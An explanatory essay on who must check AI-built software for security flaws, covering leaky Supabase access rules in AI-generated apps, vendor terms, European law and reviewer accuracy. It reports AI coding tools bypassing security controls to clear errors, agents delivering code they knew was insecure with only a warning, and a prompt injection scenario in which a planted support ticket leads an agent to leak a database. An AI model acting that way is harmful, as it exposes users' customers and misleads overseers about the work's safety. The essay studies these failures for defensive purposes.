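# Making non-expert users responsible for the security review of AI output

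## What is being asked of a user who must check AI output for security flaws?

AI systems write software, draft messages and carry out computer tasks for people who could not do that work themselves. The companies that supply these systems often leave it to the user to check the output, including for security flaws. A security flaw is a property of an output that lets someone cause harm the user did not intend, even when the output works as requested. In user review, the person who asked for the output checks it before using, sending or running it. This reviewer is often a non-expert, meaning someone who lacks the security knowledge the check requires. A professional programmer can be a non-expert in this sense.

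Whether user review protects anyone depends on what a user can see, and a small example shows how little that may be.

### The customer-records example

The owner of a physiotherapy practice, who cannot program, asks an AI app builder for a website where customers can log in, see their appointments and change their contact details. A working site is ready within the hour. The owner creates two test customers, books an appointment for each, finds no problems and publishes the site. Any visitor who knows how to request the data can now read every customer's record.

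The cause lies in a part of the app that users don't see on screen. Lovable, one of the best-known app builders, usually stores an app's data with Supabase, a hosted database service. The page in the visitor's browser sends requests straight to the database, along with a key that anyone can copy from the page's source code. The key is public by design. The German trade site KIberblick explains in *Lovable-Apps* (2026) that only the access rules inside the database determine whether a visitor gets their own records or everybody's. These rules are called row-level security (RLS), because the database checks for each row of a table whether the requester may access it. Supabase offers an automatic check for tables that lack this protection. Its page on the check, *RLS Disabled in Public*, classes the omission as an error because anyone with the project's address can then create, read, change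 and delete rows.

A specialist would check in the database settings whether row-level security is on for each table and what each rule permits. The specialist would then request the whole table without logging in, which the app itself never does. The owner has no reason to do any of this. The table below compares a sound version of the app with the flawed one, assuming that the app's own pages request only the signed-in customer's rows.

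| What someone does | Result with correct access rules | Result with no access rules |
|---|---|---|
| A customer signs in and opens their appointments | Their own appointments | Their own appointments |
| A customer changes a phone number | The change takes effect | The change takes effect |
| The owner signs in as a test customer | The test customer's data | The test customer's data |
| A visitor without an account opens the site | A login page | A login page |
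| A visitor copies the public key and requests the whole table | No rows | Every customer's record |

Only the last line differs, and nobody who uses the app as intended ever does what it describes, so the owner could run the site for years without getting any evidence about it. If the builder had also left out the filter on the app's own pages, customers would have seen strangers' appointments, and the owner would have heard about it within a day.

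An app's visible behavior may mislead its owner about security. Supabase warns that turning on row-level security blocks access through the public key until someone writes rules that allow it. An owner who turned it on and did nothing else would see the app break, then see it work again after turning the protection off. AI coding tools also clear visible errors by weakening or bypassing security controls. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, traced 1,186 vulnerabilities to their origins and attributed 100 of them to this behavior. In one app, the tool got around a Supabase login error by adding a second login route with a fixed username and password in the code.

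The physiotherapy practice is invented, but its flaw is real. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's public catalogue of vulnerabilities, reports that weak row-level rules let strangers read or write arbitrary tables of sites that Lovable had generated up to April 2025. Anyone could also read and alter the Supabase database of Moltbook, a social network for AI systems whose founder said he had written none of its code. *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026), a column for the Chinese outlet TMTPost, reports that the security firm Wiz found 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses in that database.

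Estimates of how common the flaw is depend on which apps are examined. The Hamburg security firm Crissy Field examined 34,545 Lovable projects that use Supabase. According to KIberblick, 24,664 pages sent database entries to a visitor who had not logged in, and 7,403 of those included email addresses. These counts should not be read as a leak rate, because some of the addresses were public contacts or test data, the sample was not representative, and Crissy Field sells security reviews. Supabase has since tightened its defaults for new projects, but the change does not affect existing tables. Deng and colleagues give a firmer figure for a narrower group. They used AI tools to audit 200 live apps, had two people confirm each finding against the running site, and found at least one vulnerability in 182 of the apps. In 64% of the apps they found broken access control, the category that includes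 the practice owner's flaw. All 200 were open-source projects built with two coding tools, so the base rate, the share of apps that are flawed before anyone reviews them, may differ for commercial software.

### Why a successful trial proves little

People judge most qualities of a product by sampling. A few pages of a translation give a fair idea of the rest, and an hour with an app shows whether the buttons are in sensible places. But calling an app secure means that no request or sequence of requests, from anyone, leads to the harm in question. No number of successful uses can establish this, because a single counterexample would disprove it.

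Long use without a failure is evidence that random faults are rare. If one request in a thousand fails by chance, a user who makes 3,000 requests has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. But no amount of ordinary use will reveal a fault that ordinary requests never trigger. An attacker deliberately looks for cases the user never tried, and needs to find only one that fails.

Trial and error also tends to leave the mistakes that users don't notice. When an AI tool invents a function that does not exist, the app usually crashes and someone has it fixed. The invented functions that Deng and colleagues still found in live apps had caused no obvious error. In one app, the code called a non-existent encryption function, the error handling suppressed the failure, and the app kept storing its secrets without effective encryption. More than half of the vulnerabilities in the audit, 658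 of 1,186, came from security requirements that the user had not specified and the tool had not added, such as checking permissions on the server. Users may not notice that these requirements are missing, because they often have no visible effect.

Testing by non-experts still has some value. One of the audited apps had a login that looked up the email address but never checked the password. According to a comment in the code, the check was to be added later and people would just be let in for now. Logging in with the right password would not have revealed the flaw, but a single attempt with a wrong one would have. That test takes no expertise, though the owner has to think of trying it. Another app in the audit would have misled even a suspicious tester. The AI tool had added a key check to a new group of addresses on the server but left eleven older ones without it. Someone who tried the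 new addresses without a key would have been refused and reasonably concluded that the check worked.

### Four functions of "human review"

A rule that a human must review AI output can refer to any of four functions: detecting a flaw, having the authority to stop it, consenting to a risk, or being accountable afterwards. Each function requires something different of a person, and a person can have one without the others.

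The practice owner doesn't have the knowledge to recognise that the customer table has no access rules. The owner's position gives them full authority over the release, since the site goes live only if they publish it, but nothing on the screen gives them a reason to hold it back.

An AI agent can also notice a security risk and still deliver the insecure code. Deng and colleagues had AI agents repeat 70 tasks that had originally introduced vulnerabilities, running each task three times in each of eight configurations. The vulnerability came back in 434 of the 1,680 runs. In 90 of those, the agent had explicitly acknowledged the risk in the record of its work but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix. Such a warning offers protection only if it reaches someone who understands it and can act on it.

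Consent requires some understanding of what one is agreeing to, and a click is weak evidence of that. The security firm Claroc checked 37,571 web apps that people had built and published with the AI system Grok, and 94.7% of them opened without a login. KIberblick's *Grok Build* (2026) reports that the publishing dialogue offered "Anyone with the link", "Invited users" and "Only you", and that the first option was already selected in Claroc's own account. Most of the open apps were harmless, such as games and calculators, and their makers may well have wanted strangers to visit. Roughly one in ten held internal or personal data, including a briefing from an intensive care unit with a patient's laboratory values. The makers of both kinds of app could have published them with the same click.

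Platforms defend such settings as the user's choice. In Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), Amjad Masad, the chief executive of the app builder Replit, says that users choose whether their apps are public and can change the setting at any time. That is a fair answer to the charge that the platform acted without permission, but users may not have known what their apps would show to strangers. The practice owner also cannot consent for the customers, whose records are at stake and who never saw the setting.

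Accountability is the easiest of the four to assign, because a contract or a law can do it in one sentence. Lovable disputes the entry in the government catalogue, and NIST records its reason there, which is that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application". This may be correct about who answers for a leak, but it does not ensure that someone who knows what to look for checks the access rules. Accountability can lead to such a check indirectly, since an owner who expects to be held responsible for a leak has a motive to hire someone competent, but only if the owner already suspects that there is something to check. Deng and colleagues describe the usual result in vibe-coded apps as a mismatch between responsibility and capability.

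### The competence gap

The competence gap is the difference between what a reviewer must know to recognise a flaw and what that reviewer knows. It depends on both the person and the task, so it makes little sense to sort people into competent and incompetent reviewers. The practice owner would easily spot a double booking or a reminder addressed to the wrong patient, and could find out whether a site opens without a login by visiting it in a private browser window. But the same owner would not know how to check the access rules. Dor Zvi, who runs the security firm Red Access, told Axios that his mother builds apps with Lovable and that he does not expect her to think about role-based access.

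Specialists also overlook security flaws. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-Y9HESEM8 · supabase/supabase* documents a flaw that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found in Supabase's own code. The server took the names of an organisation and a project as separate inputs, looked up how much data the organisation had agreed to share with AI features, and then opened the project's data without checking that the project belonged to that organisation. The people who maintain this code build access controls for a living. As in the practice owner's app, a check is missing but every legitimate request gets the right answer.

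Whether an open table is a flaw depends on what the app's owner intended, and the owner knows that better than any outside expert. When Red Access reported many exposed apps, the app builder Base44 replied that the owners of two of them had made them public deliberately. A specialist can establish that strangers can read a table, which is a flaw if the table holds appointments but not if it holds opening hours. For many tables in between, only the owner can say who should have access.

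### Habits, agents and hidden instructions

A user who knows how to spot a security flaw must still review the code to find it. Vibe coding, a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in 2025, means building software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code without reading it closely. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) collected 132 accounts of how vibe coders check the results. They skipped testing and review in 36% of the accounts, simply trusted the code in another 18%, and tested or edited it by hand in 29%. The sample was chosen to find people who check little and excluded experienced developers who review carefully, so these shares can't be generalized to all AI users. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough checking, may explain part of this pattern. It can lower the catch rate, the share of flawed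 outputs that a reviewer rejects, even when the reviewer knows enough to spot the flaw.

A user could in principle inspect AI-written software at leisure. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Before some of these actions, it shows the user a permission prompt, which is a request to approve or refuse the action. These prompts interrupt other work, often many times a day, and most of the requests are harmless, so users pay less attention to them. This decline in attention is called approval fatigue.

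Agents also make possible an attack that doesn't depend on a mistake in the app. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material an AI reads to make it act against the user's wishes. Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* relays a scenario from the security firm General Analysis that could easily happen to the physiotherapy practice. A developer asks a coding agent to list the latest support tickets. The agent reaches the Supabase database through an account that bypasses all row-level security, so even flawless access rules would not restrict it. One of the tickets comes from an attacker and contains instructions that can lead the agent to copy private data to a place where the attacker can read it. If the agent asks for permission first, the developer sees a database query, which they would expect anyway because listing support tickets requires database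 queries.

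## Who makes users responsible for the check, and on what grounds?

A developer who approves an AI tool's database query has usually already accepted responsibility for it by agreeing to the vendor's terms at sign-up. Government guidance gives some programmers the same responsibility at work. A few European rules instead require the person who does the checking to be competent.

### What the vendors' terms assign

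GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, sells AI coding tools under the name Copilot. Its terms of service, in force since 27 April 2026, do not guarantee that the tools' output is free of vulnerabilities, and they make the user "responsible for reviewing, testing, and validating any Output before use". A separate document, listed in GitHub's *Customer Terms*, covers companies that license generative AI directly from GitHub.

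Microsoft's consumer assistant is a separate product that is also called Copilot. Its October 2025 terms make users "solely responsible" for the actions Copilot takes at their request and for any consequences. The same terms describe Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only". When that line spread online in 2026, Microsoft dismissed it as outdated, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer*. Microsoft lists terms for Copilot's actions among the October 2025 additions, so the clause on responsibility is not left over from an earlier version.

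OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals who live outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, require users to evaluate output for accuracy and suitability to their purpose, with human review "as appropriate", before they use or share it. This requirement doesn't mention security, but an app that leaks its customers' records isn't suitable for its purpose. The mid-2025 version of OpenAI's contract for business customers made the customer solely responsible for the same evaluation. Similarly, Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms barred users from relying on output without confirming it independently, and made them responsible for actions the service took on their behalf.

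Users have more responsibility when the AI acts for them. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated 13 November 2026, make users responsible for what agents do and share on their behalf. Users must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing actions and communications. The required oversight therefore increases with the potential consequences, regardless of the user's ability to provide it. OpenAI also tells users not to enable a third-party app unless they know and trust it and have read its terms and privacy policy.

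GitHub and Microsoft also require users to indemnify them, which means covering the company's costs if someone else brings a claim over how the user used the tool. For GitHub, this includes claims over output that users build into their own products, so a person who sells an app containing a flaw written by Copilot could owe GitHub its legal costs. OpenAI requires an indemnity only from businesses and organisations. It limits its own liability to $100 or the amount the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. Mandatory law can override clauses like these.

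None of these vendors requires users to know about security, though GitHub and OpenAI set a minimum age, normally 13. The gap between what users are asked to check and what they know is widest in GitHub Spark, which builds and publishes web apps for people who write no code. GitHub's *Application card* for its agents warns that Spark may introduce vulnerabilities, urges care with apps that manage personal data, and tells users to "always review and test the generated application thoroughly". The card recommends using Spark's preview to confirm that the app behaves correctly, but a preview would not have revealed the physiotherapy practice's open customer table. The card also warns that mistakes in AI output may be hard to detect. GitHub does some checking itself, since another of its agents automatically scans the code it writes for vulnerabilities, but the final check of a Spark app is still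 left to its user, who is the person least likely to know how to do it.

Some vendors accept part of the cost of copyright claims, a risk that users can't judge well. A programmer has little chance of telling whether a suggested function resembles someone's copyrighted code. Under its service terms, OpenAI indemnifies business customers and developers against third-party claims that output infringes intellectual property, unless the customer should have known about the infringement, or switched off or ignored the relevant safety features. The terms include no similar indemnity for security flaws. The two risks aren't fully comparable, because a copyright claim depends mostly on the output, while the harm from a security flaw depends heavily on where and how someone uses the code. But the indemnity shows that a vendor can take on a risk without covering customers who ignore its safeguards.

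### "Sole responsibility" in British government

The UK Government's guidance *AI Coding Assistants for developers in HMG*, updated on 18 December 2025, is for people who program for His Majesty's Government. Its wording is as strict as any vendor's. Programmers must understand the code an assistant produces and "take sole responsibility for any changes". They should commit a change to the project's shared code only if they understand it.

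Professional programmers can follow both rules by accepting only code they understand and taking responsibility for it. A person who can't read code would have to reject all of it. Vendors that sell app builders to such people in effect hold them responsible for the code without requiring them to understand it.

"Sole" is also a poor description of these programmers' responsibility, because although the individual answers for the code, several other people and tools have a chance to catch what the individual misses. At least one colleague must review a change before it enters the main version of the software. Technical protections block unchecked changes to that version, other software scans for vulnerabilities, and small commits reduce the reviewers' load. Programmers should also check the version of any outside software package the assistant adds against trusted sources, because an attacker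 could publish a malicious package under a version number that AI models tend to invent.

According to the guidance, coding assistants "may introduce unacceptable risks" where a team develops, maintains and deploys a live service from a single environment. This warning applies directly to all-in-one app builders, which offer that arrangement as a convenience. The practice owner describes, edits and publishes the site in the same place.

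A weaker claim in the UK Government's guidance is that code is easier to safeguard than free-form text, because programmers can test it against verifiable instructions. That holds for what the code should do, but much less for what it should prevent, since users often leave security requirements out of their instructions. The guidance also calls for vulnerability scanning, so it doesn't rest on this claim alone. Britain's cyber security agency has also made demands of the companies that make the tools.

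### Rules that make competence a condition

Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, deployers of high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*, paragraph 2). A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system in a professional capacity. This differs from a vendor's terms, which make whoever happens to be using the product responsible for checking.

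Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires companies that make high-risk systems to build them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. The Act is one of the few laws to name automation bias. Article 14(4)(b) requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it, though awareness may not be enough to overcome it.

These provisions would not help the practice owner. The high-risk category covers AI in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, along with AI in certain regulated products. A coding assistant that writes an appointment site normally falls outside it. The provisions also do not bind anyone yet, because an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk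 systems must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, also applies to systems that are not high-risk, and the same amendment weakened it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the two versions. Providers and deployers formerly had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. They must now take measures "to support the development" of that literacy, but are expressly not required to guarantee any specific level for any individual. A&O Shearman call this an obligation of means, which is a duty to make an effort but not to achieve the result.

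According to the preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers softened the duty because a strict one did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. The European Commission had proposed dropping it for companies and leaving encouragement to public authorities, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in the softer form, according to Cuatrecasas.

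Even the old version would have done little for user review of code. It protected people who operate AI on an organisation's behalf, not the customers of an app builder, who operate it on their own. The Act also defines AI literacy as a general understanding of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms, which someone could have without knowing what a row-level access rule is.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the most demanding account of what a reviewer needs. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers automated decisions about people, such as benefit claims and job applications, and calls human involvement meaningful only if it improves those decisions. The EDPS argues that adding a person to the process doesn't ensure this and should not serve to deflect accountability for what the system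 does. Some overseers fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves right, and others feel too unqualified to challenge it.

Expertise doesn't solve the whole problem either. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

In May 2026 the supervisor turned this analysis into a list of things an institution can verify. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* includes the following for people who supervise such systems:

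- qualifications in the relevant field, with an up-to-date record of the competences each role needs
- realistic time for each review and a maximum workload per shift
- authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal
- regular tests with planted errors, in which the institution measures how accurately and quickly the reviewer responds

The last item matters most here because it replaces an assumption about the reviewer with a measured catch rate. None of the vendor terms described above include anything like it. The EDPS also holds that oversight can't make up for bad design, and that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until it is fixed. The checklist is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, so no app builder has to follow it, and it was written with decisions about people in mind, not code.

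### The case for leaving the duty with the user

There are practical reasons for the vendors' position besides legal self-protection. Users know what their app is for and who should see its data. The same code may be harmless in a demo on a laptop and dangerous on a public site that handles medical appointments, and a company whose tool writes millions of programs can't investigate the purpose of each.

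Users also control what happens next. OpenAI's terms on agents start from the premise that the user decides "what access, authority, and instructions" to give them. The person who publishes the site or approves the command is often the last one who can prevent harm, and it would be odd if they owed nothing to the people who might be harmed.

If the vendor always paid for leaks, users would have less reason to choose the private setting, read a warning or keep real customer data out of a prototype, a problem economists call moral hazard. Careful users would share the cost through higher prices, and vendors might withdraw useful features from everyone. GitHub's command-line agent, for instance, normally asks before it changes files or runs commands, but users can grant it every permission in advance. Someone who knowingly does that on a computer full of other people's data has a weak case for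 being spared the consequences.

These arguments are reasonable, and they may be enough to make an experienced programmer responsible for the check. For non-experts, they support narrower duties than the terms impose. Users know the context, so the terms could require them to say who should see which data. Users also control publication, so the terms could require them to wait until someone competent has reviewed the output. The worry about carelessness justifies holding them to warnings they could understand. But none of these arguments shows that users can find a flaw they don't know how to recognise. Experiments with code assistants suggest that even programmers often miss security flaws.

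### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The argument from carelessness is only about the user's incentives, but the vendor has incentives too. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. One way to do this is to make the party who can avoid an accident most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider", bear its cost. That party then has a reason to prevent the accident, and it need not be the one who made the last mistake.

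An example with invented figures shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a platform hosts 10,000 small apps, one in ten has an open customer table, and each open table causes €2,000 of harm on average. A specialist charges €500 to review one app. The platform could build an automatic check for all the apps for €200,000. Assume either check finds every open table and leads to a repair at no further cost.

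| Rule | What well-informed parties do | Cost of checks | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner bears the loss | Owners skip the review | €0 | €2 million | €2 million |
| The law obliges every owner to hire a specialist | Every owner pays for a review | €5 million | €0 | €5 million |
| The platform bears the loss | The platform builds the check | €200,000 | €0 | €200,000 |

In the first row, owners know the risk and must pay for any leak, but they still skip the review because it costs €500 and the expected loss per app is only €200. Making them liable shifts the cost of leaks to them without preventing any. If an open table caused more than €5,000 of harm, informed owners would pay for the review, but the platform's check would still cost one twenty-fifth as much. Real owners are in a worse position because most can't estimate the risk at all.

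In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test. Because courts often can't tell which precaution is cheapest, they proposed asking which party is best placed to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them, and to act on the result. For missing access rules, that party will usually be the platform or the database host. It sees the same mistake across thousands of projects and can change a default for all new ones, as Supabase has done.

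Users still have some duties under this argument. If the platform paid for every leak, including those from tables that owners had knowingly opened, owners would have less reason to be careful. A sensible division would make the platform responsible for finding open tables and the owner responsible for saying what is meant to be public, when asked in words the owner understands. The result of Calabresi's test also depends on the tool. A small open-source project may be unable to check what strangers build with its code, while a bank that adopts such a tool can afford its own specialists.

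A user who clicks through standard terms isn't bargaining over who checks what, though in theory such bargaining could lead the two sides to the efficient division, whatever the law says. Someone who doesn't know about access rules also won't ask for a better price in return for taking on the risk of getting them wrong.

### Blame and the nearest human

Giving a duty to the wrong person can also do harm by settling who is at fault too early. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can take the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

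One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, but years of routine automation had given the pilots little practice for that situation.

Unlike those pilots, the practice owner chose the tool, decided when to publish and earns money from the site, so some responsibility is fair. But the owner, like the pilots, has formal control over a system without fully understanding it. A developer whose employer has them approve agents' requests all day is closer to Elish's operators, because somebody else chose the tool and the pace of work.

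If an investigation ends by blaming the user for not reviewing the code, nobody has to ask why the tool produced an open table or why the platform published it without a warning. The EDPS checklist guards against this by calling for institutions to trace the underlying cause after a failure and to avoid scapegoating. Lovable directs the inquiry back to the customer when it objects to its entry in the US vulnerability catalogue.

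### What European liability law changes

A vendor's terms bind the user, but they can't take away rights that the law gives to other people. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes producers pay for harm from defective products without proof of negligence, and it expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. Producers can't exclude this liability by contract. They remain liable for a defective product even if a hacker's attack contributed to the harm, and they can be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update. Where technical complexity makes a case excessively hard to prove, courts may presume the defect or the causal link.

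Much of the harm from insecure apps still falls outside the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Exposure of a person's records alone is not enough. The practice's patients would therefore normally have no product liability claim over the open table, and the practice could not recover its own business losses. The patients' more obvious route is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which allows compensation for non-material harm. For exposed data, the most common kind of harm, they would claim first against the practice, because it decides why and how to use their data. The platform may also have duties as a processor of the data.

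Under the directive's preamble, information, including the mere source code of software, is not a product. An app builder that hosts a running app looks like a supplier of software, while an assistant that suggests twenty lines for someone else's program may not, and courts will have to decide where the line falls. The directive also lets courts reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. A vendor could argue that a user who ignored the duty to review was at fault. The success of that argument should depend on what the user could have noticed. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault-based claims easier in AI cases.

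The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, applies before anyone has suffered harm. It requires makers of connected hardware and software to assess security risks, deliver products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and deal with flaws found later. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Authorities enforce these duties with fines, and a breach can also help an injured person show that a product was defective under the liability directive.

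The practice owner's site lacked secure defaults, but the Act mostly doesn't apply to it. The Act doesn't cover ordinary websites and online services unless a connected product depends on them. It is more likely to cover a coding tool that users install on their own computers, or a phone app that someone builds with AI and sells. For the app, the duties fall first on the seller, who becomes a manufacturer and must carry out the risk assessment even if they can't read the code.

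## When does a review tell anyone anything?

A seller who can't read code can still write in a risk assessment that a person reviewed the app and approved it. That entry should reassure readers only to the extent that this reviewer rejects flawed outputs more often than sound ones.

### How an approval changes the risk

The calculation needs the base rate of flawed outputs (p), the reviewer's catch rate (c), and the false alarm rate (f), which is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects.

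In a large batch, the reviewer approves 1 − c of the flawed outputs, so outputs that are both flawed and approved make up p(1 − c) of the batch. Outputs that are sound and approved make up (1 − p)(1 − f). Dividing the flawed approvals by all approvals gives the share of approved outputs that are still flawed:

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If c equals f, the factor 1 − c cancels out and leaves p, so an approved output is exactly as likely to be flawed as an unreviewed one. The formula doesn't include the reviewer's effort, so careful work lowers the risk only if it makes the reviewer better at rejecting flawed outputs in particular.

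The owner of the physiotherapy practice approves the site after testing it whether or not the customer table is open, so the owner's catch rate and false alarm rate for access rules are both zero. If a more suspicious owner refused half of all AI-built sites on principle, both rates would be 50%, but the sites this owner accepted would have open customer tables just as often as those the first owner accepted.

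An approval multiplies the odds that an output is flawed by (1 − c)/(1 − f), where c is the catch rate and f is the false alarm rate. With a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, the odds fall to a ninth of what they were. If the catch rate is lower than the false alarm rate, approval raises the odds. That can happen when security gets in the way of the app, as when an owner rejects a version whose new access rules block customers and approves one that works because the rules are off.

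### An example with three reviewers

Suppose an AI tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed. A specialist spends 30 minutes reviewing each output, a rushed programmer spends three minutes, and a layperson spends six minutes and ends up guessing. All the figures are invented.

| | Specialist | Rushed programmer | Layperson who guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 30% | 20% |
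| False alarm rate | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Flaws passed | 20 | 70 | 80 |
| Sound outputs rejected | 45 | 90 | 180 |
| Share of approved outputs still flawed | 2.3% | 8.0% | 10% |
| Hours spent | 500 | 50 | 100 |

The layperson stops 20 flaws, but anyone could expect to stop as many by discarding every fifth output unread. Someone who discarded four out of five would pass only 20 flaws, as few as the specialist, but would also throw away 720 sound outputs. The number of flaws a reviewer stops therefore means little without the number of sound outputs the reviewer also stops. If the tool replaced rejected outputs until 1,000 were approved, the layperson's set would contain about 100 flaws, the programmer's 80 and the specialist's 23.

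A reviewer's records don't show the catch rate, the share of flaws the reviewer finds, because nobody writes down the flaws they missed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study of AI-written medical notes in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed a lot, or the software may have raised false alarms, and the two percentages aren't enough to tell which. To measure a catch rate, someone has to test the reviewer on outputs whose flaws are already known.

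The specialist's 500 hours are a problem for anyone who uses AI to save time. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, calls it incoherent to count on both the time savings of general-purpose AI and the safety of human review. An officer can weigh a risk score from a narrow tool against other knowledge of the case without checking how the tool worked. A general-purpose system does the analysis itself, so the reviewer has to check that analysis. This argument is too strong for some security flaws, since requesting a table as a stranger takes far less time than building the app, but users have to know to try it.

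### Sensitivity and readiness to reject

A layperson who is guessing could become much more suspicious without getting any better at telling flawed work from sound work. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, treats suspicion and skill separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes sensitivity, written d′, as "how far apart flawed and sound work look" to the overseer. The criterion is the point at which the overseer starts to judge work as flawed.

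Sensitivity and the criterion are both calculated from the catch rate, c, and the false alarm rate, f. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for people checking AI-assisted work. Sensitivity is z(c) − z(f), and the criterion is −½[z(c) + z(f)], where z(x) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share x of the area to its left. A higher criterion means more reluctance to reject. The specialist in the example has a sensitivity of about 2.5, the programmer 0.8 and the layperson zero. The programmer and the layperson have almost the same criterion, 0.9 and 0.8, so the programmer does better because they can tell some insecure output from secure output, not because they are stricter.

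How strict a reviewer should be depends on the base rate and on what mistakes cost. In simplified form, the best rule is to reject an output when the evidence is at least this many times likelier for a flawed output than for a sound one:

[(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a needless rejection / cost of a missed flaw]

If 10% of outputs are flawed, there are nine sound outputs for every flawed one. When a missed flaw and a needless rejection do equal harm, the reviewer should reject only on evidence that is at least nine times as likely to appear in a flawed output as in a sound one. If a missed flaw does nine times as much harm, any evidence that points towards a flaw is enough. A reviewer who can only guess sees nothing that is more likely in flawed outputs than in sound ones, so their best policy is either to approve everything or to reject everything, depending on how harmful each mistake is. Reviewing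 case by case can't beat the better of those two policies, and it takes time. A user who clicks "approve" without reading may therefore be behaving sensibly, given what they can see.

Telling people to be more careful mostly makes them readier to reject, so they reject more of both the insecure and the secure output. That can still be worthwhile for people who have some sensitivity, meaning some ability to tell the two apart. *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions* (Canfield and Fischhoff, 2018) found that, for phishing, correcting people's response bias could bring a greater net benefit than improving their sensitivity.

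An AI's advice can shift the criterion without anyone noticing. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present among 16 words. Some got recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time. The recommendations changed neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity, but people who received them needed less evidence before saying the theme was present. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but this knowledge didn't affect the criterion. All the participants were lay people solving word puzzles, so the study is only weak evidence of how security specialists would respond to AI advice.

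Rare flaws also shift the criterion. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to say there was nothing there, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. The pooled figure may overstate the shift, because smaller studies reported larger effects. The shift was also larger when people were told after each image whether they had been right, and users of AI output seldom get that feedback.

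If reviewers of AI output respond in the same way, they will be less attentive when the model is safer. Fewer flaws would get through overall because there would be fewer to miss, but reviewers would be more likely to miss each remaining one. The EDPS checklist calls for tests with planted errors, but these will overstate a reviewer's everyday catch rate if errors are much more common in the test than at work.

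### Hidden, unreadable and overlooked evidence

A low catch rate can have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. The reviewer may be unable to see the evidence, may see it but be unable to interpret it, or may be able to interpret it but not look. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists matching conditions for successful monitoring: the information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly.

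The practice owner can't see the evidence that the table is open, so more time or willpower wouldn't help. Somebody has to make that evidence visible, for instance by having the app builder request every table as a stranger would and display the results.

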